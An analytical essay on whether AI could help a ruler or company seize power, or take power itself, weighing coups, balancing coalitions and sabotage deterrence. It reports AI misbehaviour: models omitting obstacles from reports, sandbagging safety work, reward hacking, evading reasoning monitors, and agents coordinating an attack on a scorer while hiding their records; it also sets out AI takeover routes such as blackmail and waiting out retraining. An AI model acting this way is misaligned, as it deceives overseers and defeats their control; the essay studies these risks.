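In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. That weakens a ruler's main advantage with machines, the chance to rehearse a crisis, because a system that can recognise a rehearsal may behave differently in a real crisis.

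Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. OpenAI based its earlier findings about evasion largely on tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It said that GPT-6 Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require. A complicated betrayal by a model might therefore still be visible in late 2026 to someone monitoring its reasoning. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers also found that the model did less than it could on safety research without saying so, though they had no evidence that this was strategic.

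Some models did better in independent tests. The startup Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in a test to get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A plotter who had to use whichever company would help him might not get the most reliable model. We also cannot infer much from released models about the ones that a company's head could use in private. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control.

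None of these results shows a model trying to seize power for itself. Most of the failures came from models that pursued an assigned task too far or described their work inaccurately. Such failures would still be a serious problem for a plotter, because a system that hacked an extra target on its own initiative could expose the plot before it began. But they are weak evidence that AI would wait for him to win and then remove him. The tests support the more modest conclusion that nobody in late 2026 could be confident of controlling a much more powerful system with so few people watching it.

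### The engineers he could not replace

A ruler could make his machines safer by employing people who understood them well enough to find and fix their faults, but he would then depend on those people. No regime has yet relied on AI engineers in this way, so the closest evidence concerns soldiers and secret police. *Preventive Repression* (2018), a mathematical study of rulers and their security agencies, describes how agents can use political influence to take some of the ruler's gains. Engineers who could disable his army might do the same.

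A ruler can usually keep a small group of essential people loyal cheaply, but only if he can choose them from a much larger group. In the simplified selectorate model described earlier, a ruler who needs 50 engineers and can choose from 5,000 must spend about 10 per cent of the state's revenue to keep them. If only 60 people in the country can do the work, he must spend 40 per cent, because almost all of those 60 could also expect a place under a challenger. The exact figures mean little, but the comparison shows why scarce skills would give even a small group of engineers more leverage.

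He could also force them to work. Stalin's police ran prison design bureaus in which captive engineers, including the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, developed weapons. But while a test flight can reveal a bad aeroplane design, a flaw hidden in an AI system might do nothing until the engineer who added it needed it. An engineer working under threat would have a motive to add one and, if few others understood the system, a good chance of avoiding detection.

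If the ruler replaced the engineers with AI, he would no longer have to fear them, but he would have nobody left who could tell him whether the AI was misleading him. Reducing his dependence on people thus increases the danger from misalignment, and he can avoid both dangers only if he already has good reason to trust the AI.

### What people don't tell a dictator

Repression also makes it harder for a ruler to tell how much support he has among the public or among the people who could remove him. The more people fear him, the more reason they have to hide their dislike. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998).

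Officials hide bad news too. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials' superiors demanded enormous harvests, so the officials reported harvests that did not exist. The government based its share of the grain on these reports and exported some of it while tens of millions of people starved.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make this problem worse, even though it could read millions of messages and has no job to lose. A system that learns from what people say in public and what officials write down will also learn their evasions. If the ruler acts on its conclusions, people will adapt to his policies, and the new data will seem to confirm that he was right.

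Censorship can affect a system in the same way. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The software trained on the censored text associated democracy with more negative words. A ruler who asked such a system whether his people wanted elections might get an answer that reflected his own propaganda.

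Some facts are harder to hide from machines than from officials. Satellite images can show whether fields are empty, and electricity use can show whether factories are running. A government with today's technology could have checked China's 1958 harvest reports without relying on officials. Loyalty is much harder to measure, and people who know that a machine reads their private messages will be careful about what they write.

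The AI's own reports might also mislead a ruler. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra tended to leave out known obstacles, as a dictator's officials often do. A ruler who had replaced his ministers with AI might still hear mostly good news.

Bad information makes a ruler more likely to blunder, but other people often suffer the consequences. Mao Zedong lost some influence after the Great Leap Forward, but he regained it and led China until he died in 1976. A ruler whose machines could put down any revolt would have even less need to know what people thought of him.

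### When the ruler loses and the public loses too

The problems with controlling AI may not last. Developers are trying hard to make models do what their operators want, because customers won't pay for a model that exceeds its instructions. If they succeed, someone who controls the training could use the same methods to build a system with a singular or secret loyalty. Misalignment would then no longer be a reason to expect a human-led takeover to fail. The argument from misalignment is strongest if AI becomes powerful enough to seize a country while it is still hard to control, and nobody knows whether that will happen or how long it would last.

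A ruler may also go ahead because he underestimates the danger. Suppose ruling a country is worth 100 to a plotter, his present position is worth 20, and losing control of the machines is worth nothing. If he ignores all other risks, he will try if he thinks his chance of keeping control is above 20 per cent. If the true chance is 10 per cent, a well-informed plotter will not try, but one who believes it is 40 per cent will. Among fifty people with the means to try, the most confident is the most likely to do so, and he may understand the risk least. A leader who fears that a rival is about to seize power with AI may also accept a risk he would otherwise refuse.

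Whether a failed takeover leaves the public any safer depends on when and how the machines stop obeying.

| What the machines do | What happens to the ruler | What happens to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Obey him throughout | He keeps power | They lose their say in government |
| Refuse his first illegal order and keep following the law | He fails | They keep their government |
| Act so erratically that others discover the plot | He probably fails | They probably keep their government, perhaps after violence |
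| Obey until he has won, then take control | He loses power | They are under the control of AI systems |
| Let him believe that he is in charge | He has lost power without knowing it | They are under the control of AI systems |

The plotter fails in four of the five rows, but the public keeps its government in only two of those four. In both, the machines fail him early, while courts, a parliament and other armed forces still exist. Machines that fail him later have already helped to remove the institutions that could have stopped them. An AI system that would eventually turn against a plotter therefore protects the public less than one that refuses to help him from the start.

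Some precautions reduce both dangers. Finnveden hopes governments will demand many more audits of AI systems to prevent human-led coups, since the same audits could detect misalignment. But he warns that other measures against coups could make an AI-led takeover more likely. For example, if nobody could alter a military AI system once it was in use, a president could not remove its instructions to follow the law, but engineers also could not correct it if it then began to disobey.

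## Whether rival states, companies and elites would stop it

A ruler whose machines obeyed him would still have rivals with their own resources, including other governments, competing companies, rich families and regional governors. Almost all of them would lose if one person or country gained a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in capability large enough to overpower all rivals together. The sceptic expects them to combine against the leader before that happens. They might find it easier to coordinate than citizens resisting a coup, because only a few of them would have to agree, rather than thousands.

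### The case for balancing

Political scientists use "balancing" to mean states joining forces against one that is becoming too strong. European states formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815, and the last two each removed Napoleon from power. A leader in AI would be easier to stop in one respect, because it depends on a few suppliers of advanced chips, who could slow it down without using force.

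Outside modern Europe, states have often failed to unite against a rising power. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight international systems covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BC. They had allied against Qin several times, but Qin broke up their alliances with separate deals and bribes to ministers.

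Stephen Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states combine against threats, and that power is only one of the things that make a state threatening. Intentions also matter, so a strong leader who seems friendly may attract allies instead of opponents.

### How a leader can avoid a coalition

Each rival would prefer to leave the job of stopping the leader to the others. Suppose ten rivals would each lose $10 billion if the leader won, and any of them could spend $3 billion to lower the chance of that by 10 percentage points. The spending would reduce the group's expected losses by $10 billion but the spender's own by only $1 billion, so no rival would spend anything. A rival large enough to lower the chance by 40 points for the same $3 billion would reduce its own expected losses by $4 billion, so it would act alone. One strong rival is therefore a greater threat to the leader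 than many weak ones.

A leader can also buy off possible opponents one at a time. In December 1805 Prussia was about to join the war against Napoleon, but accepted the territory of Hanover from him instead. Ten months later it went to war with him anyway, and he destroyed most of its army. Prussia was wrong to rely on a promise that Napoleon would have no reason to keep once his other enemies had lost.

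Elites inside a country can make the same mistake. In the early 2000s a small group of businessmen owned much of Russian industry. When the police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest of them, in October 2003, the others did not join forces to defend him. Each could hope to keep his fortune by staying out of politics. AI companies have even closer ties with their competitors. Amazon and Google both develop their own models, but they have also invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so they profit when it grows.

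An aggressor may need fewer resources to reassure its rivals than to bribe them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to avoid a preventive war. A rival sees the state's signals of restraint and decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the state gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate the rival. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and 30 if it went to war. It will attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 per cent, so an aggressor can succeed without being fully trusted.

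Finally, a coalition may form too late. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that even a small lead becomes insurmountable once AI can do most AI research. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and research becomes ten times as fast once a developer's AI reaches a certain level. By the time the second developer reaches that level, the first will have made 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed. The tenfold figure is invented, and a shortage of chips might keep the real one much lower. But if progress were that fast, a coalition that took six months to negotiate would face a much more capable rival than the one it was formed to oppose.

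### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the balancing argument against people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work. They argue that racing is a mistake if the assumptions behind it are true, though they don't claim that those assumptions are true.

One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Its military benefits would have to arrive too suddenly for other states to keep up or intervene. Superintelligence would also have to prevent a nuclear power from retaliating. The other assumption is that states are well informed and act rationally to protect their survival.

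If both assumptions hold, rivals will see that a successful American project would leave them at America's mercy. If they can steal the project's research, they will keep pace and the United States won't get its advantage. If they can't steal it, they may attack the data centres before the project is complete. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of this dilemma:

- Rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no race to win.
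- The United States might hide how close it was to success, which they think is unlikely for such a large project.
- Rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

This part of their argument helps the sceptic most. It shows that an informed rival would have a strong reason to interfere, but not that interfering would work. They claim only that racing brings a serious risk of war.

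They add that a race makes the builders more likely to lose control of the AI, since a very sudden advance leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the builders did keep control, the few people in charge of the project would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States too, and could stage a coup much more easily. That is a reason for a democracy not to build such a system, but it might tempt somebody who wanted to rule the United States to build one, so this part of the argument counts against the sceptic.

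Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one in nine.

This result depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If that gain is v instead of 2, the chance has to be above 1/(11 − v).

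| Value of racing alone | Holds back only if the chance that the other will do so is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | Never holds back |

The low value follows from the assumption that states want security, not conquest. A leader who wants to dominate the world values racing alone much more highly, so the sceptic's argument is weakest for the leaders who most need to be deterred. Even a state that wants only security might go ahead. In another of their examples, the United States builds superintelligence because it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it if it does, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise.

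### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect states to threaten any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. A state would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

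Fear of a disaster may not restrain a state in an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares such a race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the loss from attacking even without retaliation. If I is 1 and D is 100, victory must be worth about 12 when π is 90 per cent, but 910 when π is 10 per cent. In the model of the AI race, the severity of a disaster does not affect the decision, because waiting does not stop a rival from causing the same disaster. A credible threat of sabotage would give each state a reason to wait.

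Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that threatening to destroy a state's AI project would deter it. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because it could push the state towards less risky methods and make it spend research money on protection.

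States would also have to decide when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large number of AI systems design their own successors. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. A rival government that waited for 100 per cent might act too late, but it would struggle to justify acting at 50 per cent rather than 40.

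Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

A bid for dominance may be harder to spot than to define. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that a government watching chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed comparatively little equipment. A government might also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Suppose one in twenty large projects is a real bid, and spies flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would then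 be real bids.

A government that was sure of the danger might still not dare to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

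Some of these weaknesses could be reduced. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it, and that states can improve both abilities. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whichever country leads in AI. A country that could survive a rival's lead would not have to detect it in time to stop it.

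Sabotage is mainly a defence against world domination. China might risk a war to avoid coming under American control, but it has much less reason to risk one over an American president closing Congress. Foreign governments usually deal with whoever controls the capital, and some fight to keep a ruler in power, as Russia and Iran did for Assad. Someone who wanted to rule only his own country might avoid foreign sabotage by promising to leave other countries alone.

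### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it did not come to rule the world. Its monopoly did not even prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that began four months later.

The United States' monopoly on atomic bombs gave it less power than the word suggests. It had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. The bombs could destroy cities, but governing them would have taken soldiers, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home after the war. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

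The United States also made no serious attempt at world rule. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept, but President Harry Truman did not make the threat. So we can't learn from this case whether a leader who wanted to rule the world would have failed.

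Other countries did not unite against the United States while it alone had nuclear weapons. Western European governments feared the Soviet army more than American bombs, so they allied with the United States and helped found NATO in April 1949. The Soviet Union ended the monopoly by building its own bomb, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

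A few Soviet bombs ended the American nuclear monopoly because even a few could do terrible damage. A stolen or copied AI system might not end the leader's advantage if the leader's own system had already improved. Existing nuclear weapons could matter more. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even from superintelligence. If he is right, nuclear states would be hard to conquer. But other states would not have that protection, and nuclear weapons would not protect anyone from a takeover by their own government.

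### Conquest with local allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws the opposite lesson from three conquests. He argues that a small group can conquer a much larger society with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, with forces of a few thousand men at most, and gave Portugal control of important ports around the Indian Ocean.

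All three had local allies. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between two Inca brothers and found allies among the losing side and among peoples the Incas had conquered. A local sea captain, Timoji, encouraged Afonso to attack Goa and helped him take it.

The Tlaxcalans were balancing when they joined the weaker Spanish against the stronger Aztecs, who had threatened them for decades. They could not have known that the Spanish would prove more dangerous. An AI company could benefit from the same mistake if a government depended on it to keep up with a foreign enemy, or if one political party wanted its help against another.

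The three cases are also imperfect precedents. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population during the war. After readers emphasized the role of disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos and disruption. He also chose conquests that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Modern governments also know far more about their rivals than the Aztecs knew about Spain, and can copy their technology. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes defeat a much larger society, but they don't show how often this happens.

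### How close the competitors are

No AI developer in late 2026 has a publicly known lead large enough to overpower its competitors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on 7 September, with 53 points each on an index of model intelligence by the company Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, led with 58.

Models that anyone can download and run are further behind. Xiaomi said in September that its best such model scored 46.3 on the index. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models were about three months behind the best ones on average. The gap between countries also seems small. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. As long as these gaps stay small, a government or company that lost access to the leader's AI would still have AI that is nearly as good.

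Public scores, however, leave out what companies withhold. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web. A company's competitors and its own government may therefore know less about its lead than the scores suggest.

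A company that keeps its best AI secret gives up revenue it could spend on chips. Over many years, this should help its competitors catch up. But AI companies have raised enormous sums from investors, so one could afford to hold a model back for a year or two if it expected a large enough reward.

### When a government depends on the company

A government may be unable to stop a company whose AI it needs for its own protection. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, argues this in *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, governments will need AI to defend against AI-powered hacking, fraud, propaganda and drones. Governments can currently choose among several companies whose models are only a few months apart.

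If AI began to speed up AI research enormously, a company's lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. Only that company's own systems could then defend a country against them. As Cotra puts it, "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." The company could then exploit its exclusive access to the best AI, or secret loyalties in the government's systems.

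A company's data centres are in some country, and most use that country's electricity, so its government could still send in soldiers or cut off the power. This would be much harder if the country's air defences and banks ran on the same AI systems. The threat to do either would be more credible if the government kept a copy of the model on its own computers. But the copy would gradually fall behind the company's newest version, and it would contain any secret loyalty the company had built in.

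Buying AI from several companies would also help, as long as the leading company's competitors were good enough. The Pentagon could stop using Anthropic's products because it had other suppliers. It would not have that option in Cotra's scenario, because the other companies' AI could not defend the country against the leading company's AI.

The government could also nationalise the company, but it might need a new law first. President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. Congress would have to pass that law while the company still looked like an ordinary successful business. Nationalisation would also put the most powerful AI under the president's control, which would make an executive coup easier unless Congress or the courts shared that control.

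Cotra doubts that regulators could keep several companies evenly matched, and worries that a closer race would leave less time for safety. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. She would also require internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing that training. An outside body would have to check that companies complied.

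The requirement to sell every model would conflict with the restrictions that keep models like Mythos away from hackers. A regulator could limit sales to governments, courts, competing developers and the operators of power grids and banks. This would preserve most of the benefit, because these are the organisations that would need to defend themselves against the leader. But whoever chose the buyers would decide which of the leader's rivals could keep up with it.

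## When AI systems themselves try to take power

A president or chief executive who wanted to take over a country would start with a recognised office and people who are used to following instructions. A misaligned AI system that tried to take power for itself would have neither, and it would run on machines that people own and can switch off. A sceptic can therefore argue that an AI system that defeated humanity would soon stop working, because people keep it running.

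### AI's dependence on human industry

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a September 2026 essay, says AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, networks, technicians and long supply chains. It concludes that in most cases people could stop a hostile system by cutting its power or network connection. It also suggests that a truly intelligent system might avoid a war with humanity, since destroying its own industrial support would be self-defeating.

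The argument holds for an AI system that tried to wipe out humanity today. Power stations would fail without fuel deliveries and repair crews, probably long before the system's chips wore out. Even with electricity, if a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody made new ones, about half would be gone after three years.

But a takeover doesn't have to destroy anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in material comfort but can never regain real influence over the future. An AI system that needed technicians would have reason to keep them alive but not to let them govern. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and labourers, and many have given them no say in government.

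The system might keep people at work by paying or threatening them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, suggests in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI systems could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment once AI was in charge. Most workers wouldn't have to be allies. A power-station engineer who received her usual wages and her manager's usual instructions might never learn that an AI system controlled the company.

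If she did learn it, she and her colleagues could strike, as Berlin's workers did against Kapp. But those workers knew who had seized the capital. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned in a November 2026 lecture that an AI system could create confusion about what was happening. He said a person in the street might not know whether AI had caused a problem or whether a government or technology company was abusing AI (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A government that shut down data centres to stop a takeover could then look like the aggressor.

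The system could also wait until robots did the essential work, which would take years even on optimistic estimates of factory growth. Waiting is risky because its developers may replace or retrain it. If the chance of that were 30 per cent each year, the system would have only a 17 per cent chance of lasting five years unchanged. A misaligned system might therefore act too early, or never get the chance. It would lose less by waiting if its successors pursued the same goals, which could happen if the same training methods kept producing the same faults.

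According to a Live Science essay, advanced AI is most likely to gain control through influence, by misleading people and manipulating institutions. That would leave power stations and chip factories working. The argument from dependence is therefore much stronger against a war on humanity than against the route the essay considers most likely.

### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat people without being much cleverer than they are. He imagines that around 2036 a company trains the first AI system that can do more or less anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on the estimates he uses in Cold Takes, the computing power that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

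That would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers, so their number could grow quickly. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

Having this many copies would help with research, hacking and persuasion, but would not give them any physical force. Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to shut down servers would make a takeover harder. He thinks the systems would first need somewhere safe from shutdown, such as servers rented for them by human allies. Until then, he expects them to mostly behave well, like a discontented population that doesn't revolt until it sees a chance of winning.

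He assumes that the AI systems coordinate against people and sets aside why they would. Without that assumption, the numbers support his conclusion much less strongly, because a hundred million copies that worked for different customers and competed with one another would not act as a single force.

### Whether many AI systems would act as one

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, doubts that AI systems would suddenly start acting as a single agent. He argues that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and that today's systems can't merge. If this ability grows gradually, he thinks people will see AI systems gaining joint influence and can pull back before the harm becomes extreme. Barnett expects people to hand over control when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than people do.

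He also expects agents with different goals to settle on laws, trade and compromise, because fighting is usually wasteful even for the strong. He argues that different values won't always lead powerful agents to try to overthrow one another, since people's values differ too and most people never attempt a violent takeover. But no person has been strong enough to overpower everyone else, so peace among people may partly reflect a balance of strength that AI could upset.

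Copies of one model can coordinate more easily than human plotters. An officer in a coup has to guess what other officers will do. Two copies of the same model with the same information will usually make the same choice, so each copy's choice is good evidence of the other's. Copies also have no families to protect and no old quarrels with one another.

However, copies can behave alike without sharing a goal. If each copy is trying only to get a high score on its own task, it gains nothing by helping another copy unless the help is mutual. Systems from competing companies would have even less in common and would have to communicate unnoticed. In reply to the idea of a balance of power among AI systems, Karnofsky argues that if the systems were willing to combine, only the total resources of AI and of people would matter, but Barnett's argument is about whether they would be willing.

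### The Hugging Face attack

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack from more than a thousand transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

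OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed signs of one another and began to exchange messages. More than 50 were taking part within a few hours, and the number eventually reached 1,200.

They soon divided up the work. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to it. The agents developed rules for sharing tools, though they sometimes interfered with each other or came into conflict. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores so that the others could learn from the results.

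The attack was an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent refused after concluding that the activity was malicious, according to the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

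This is evidence against the view that AI systems would find it hard to work together. The agents organised themselves within hours, although OpenAI had tried to isolate them. They came from at least two different models, so cooperation didn't require exact copies. But both models were OpenAI's, and the agents already had a common aim because so many of them had impossible tasks. The attack is therefore weak evidence about systems whose goals conflict. The self-sacrifice is also less impressive than it sounds, because the recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left.

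Barnett's prediction of visible warnings was more accurate. The attack came long before any AI system could take over a country, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training. But according to OpenAI's own technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack had largely faded by 13 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended. The agents did depend on OpenAI's computers, which is the premise of the argument from dependence, but the company couldn't use that dependence to stop an attack it didn't know about.

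The investigators found no attempt to seize power. When agents discussed tampering with the records of their own actions, they explained it as a way to fool the automatic scorer, not people. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggests that a system trying very hard to complete a task may simply find communication and concealment useful. In the same post, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

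Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees almost the same course of events as in an attempted takeover. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. These differences matter a lot if systems acquire such aims only rarely, but little if a more capable system would adopt them as soon as people stood between it and a high score.

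### Three routes to hard power

Even a perfectly coordinated group of AI agents would need some way to overcome armed forces. Steckler writes that the agents could take control of existing weapons, build their own, or convince the armed forces not to fight.

His evidence that armies are automating slowly counts heavily against the first route, since most equipment still has human crews. Limits on factory growth would slow the second route, giving governments time to notice.

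In the third route, which needs no robots, an AI system might threaten, blackmail or persuade political or military leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. It might also control something so dangerous, such as nuclear weapons, that nobody dared to resist. Like a coup, this route depends on human obedience. Soldiers who would refuse to fire on a crowd might find it much easier to obey an order to stay in their barracks. But officers who could see that their country was under attack would have good reason to question that order. And if one leader gave way to a threat, others might not.

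Cotra describes another path, which begins inside an AI company. As people hand over more work, a group of agents could gain control of the company's operations and the development of its future models. If governments and armies depended on those models, the agents could then seize hard power. Steckler thinks this assumes people would be careless enough to let it happen. But they might not look careless at the time, because each step would bring benefits and would seem safe if the systems had behaved well so far.

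Steckler thinks that poorly controlled AI, especially in military use, already poses serious threats short of a takeover, and that many measures against those threats would also make a takeover less likely. But he objects to the belief that recent incidents are the first stage of a military overthrow.

### How the obstacles combine

Steckler mainly argues that the obstacles compound. Like the human plotter in the earlier example, an AI system with an even chance of overcoming each of five independent obstacles would overcome all five only about 3 per cent of the time.

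But a single cause could weaken all the obstacles together. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI becomes so capable, and people so dependent on it, that it has a 95 per cent chance of overcoming each obstacle. Otherwise, its chance of overcoming each one is 38.75 per cent. The overall chance of overcoming any single obstacle is still 50 per cent, since 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3875 = 0.5.

| Case | Chance of this case | Chance at each obstacle | Chance of overcoming all five |
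|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI and dependent people | 20% | 95% | 77% |
| Anything else | 80% | 39% | 0.9% |
| Both cases together | 100% | 50% | 16% |

The joint chance is about five times as high as before, although no single obstacle has become weaker on average. Nearly all of that chance comes from the first case. If that case had a 2 per cent chance instead of 20, and each obstacle still fell half the time overall, the joint chance would be about 4 per cent. The dispute is therefore more about how likely something is to remove most of the obstacles together than about how many obstacles there are.

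Having several routes also raises the overall chance of a takeover. If each of Steckler's three routes independently had a 3 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 9 per cent. An AI system might not get to try all three, because a failed attempt could lead people to shut it down. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't establish the rest, and that blocking one path doesn't show that the overall risk is low until someone has examined the alternatives and the weaknesses they share.

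### When an AI system would do better to cooperate

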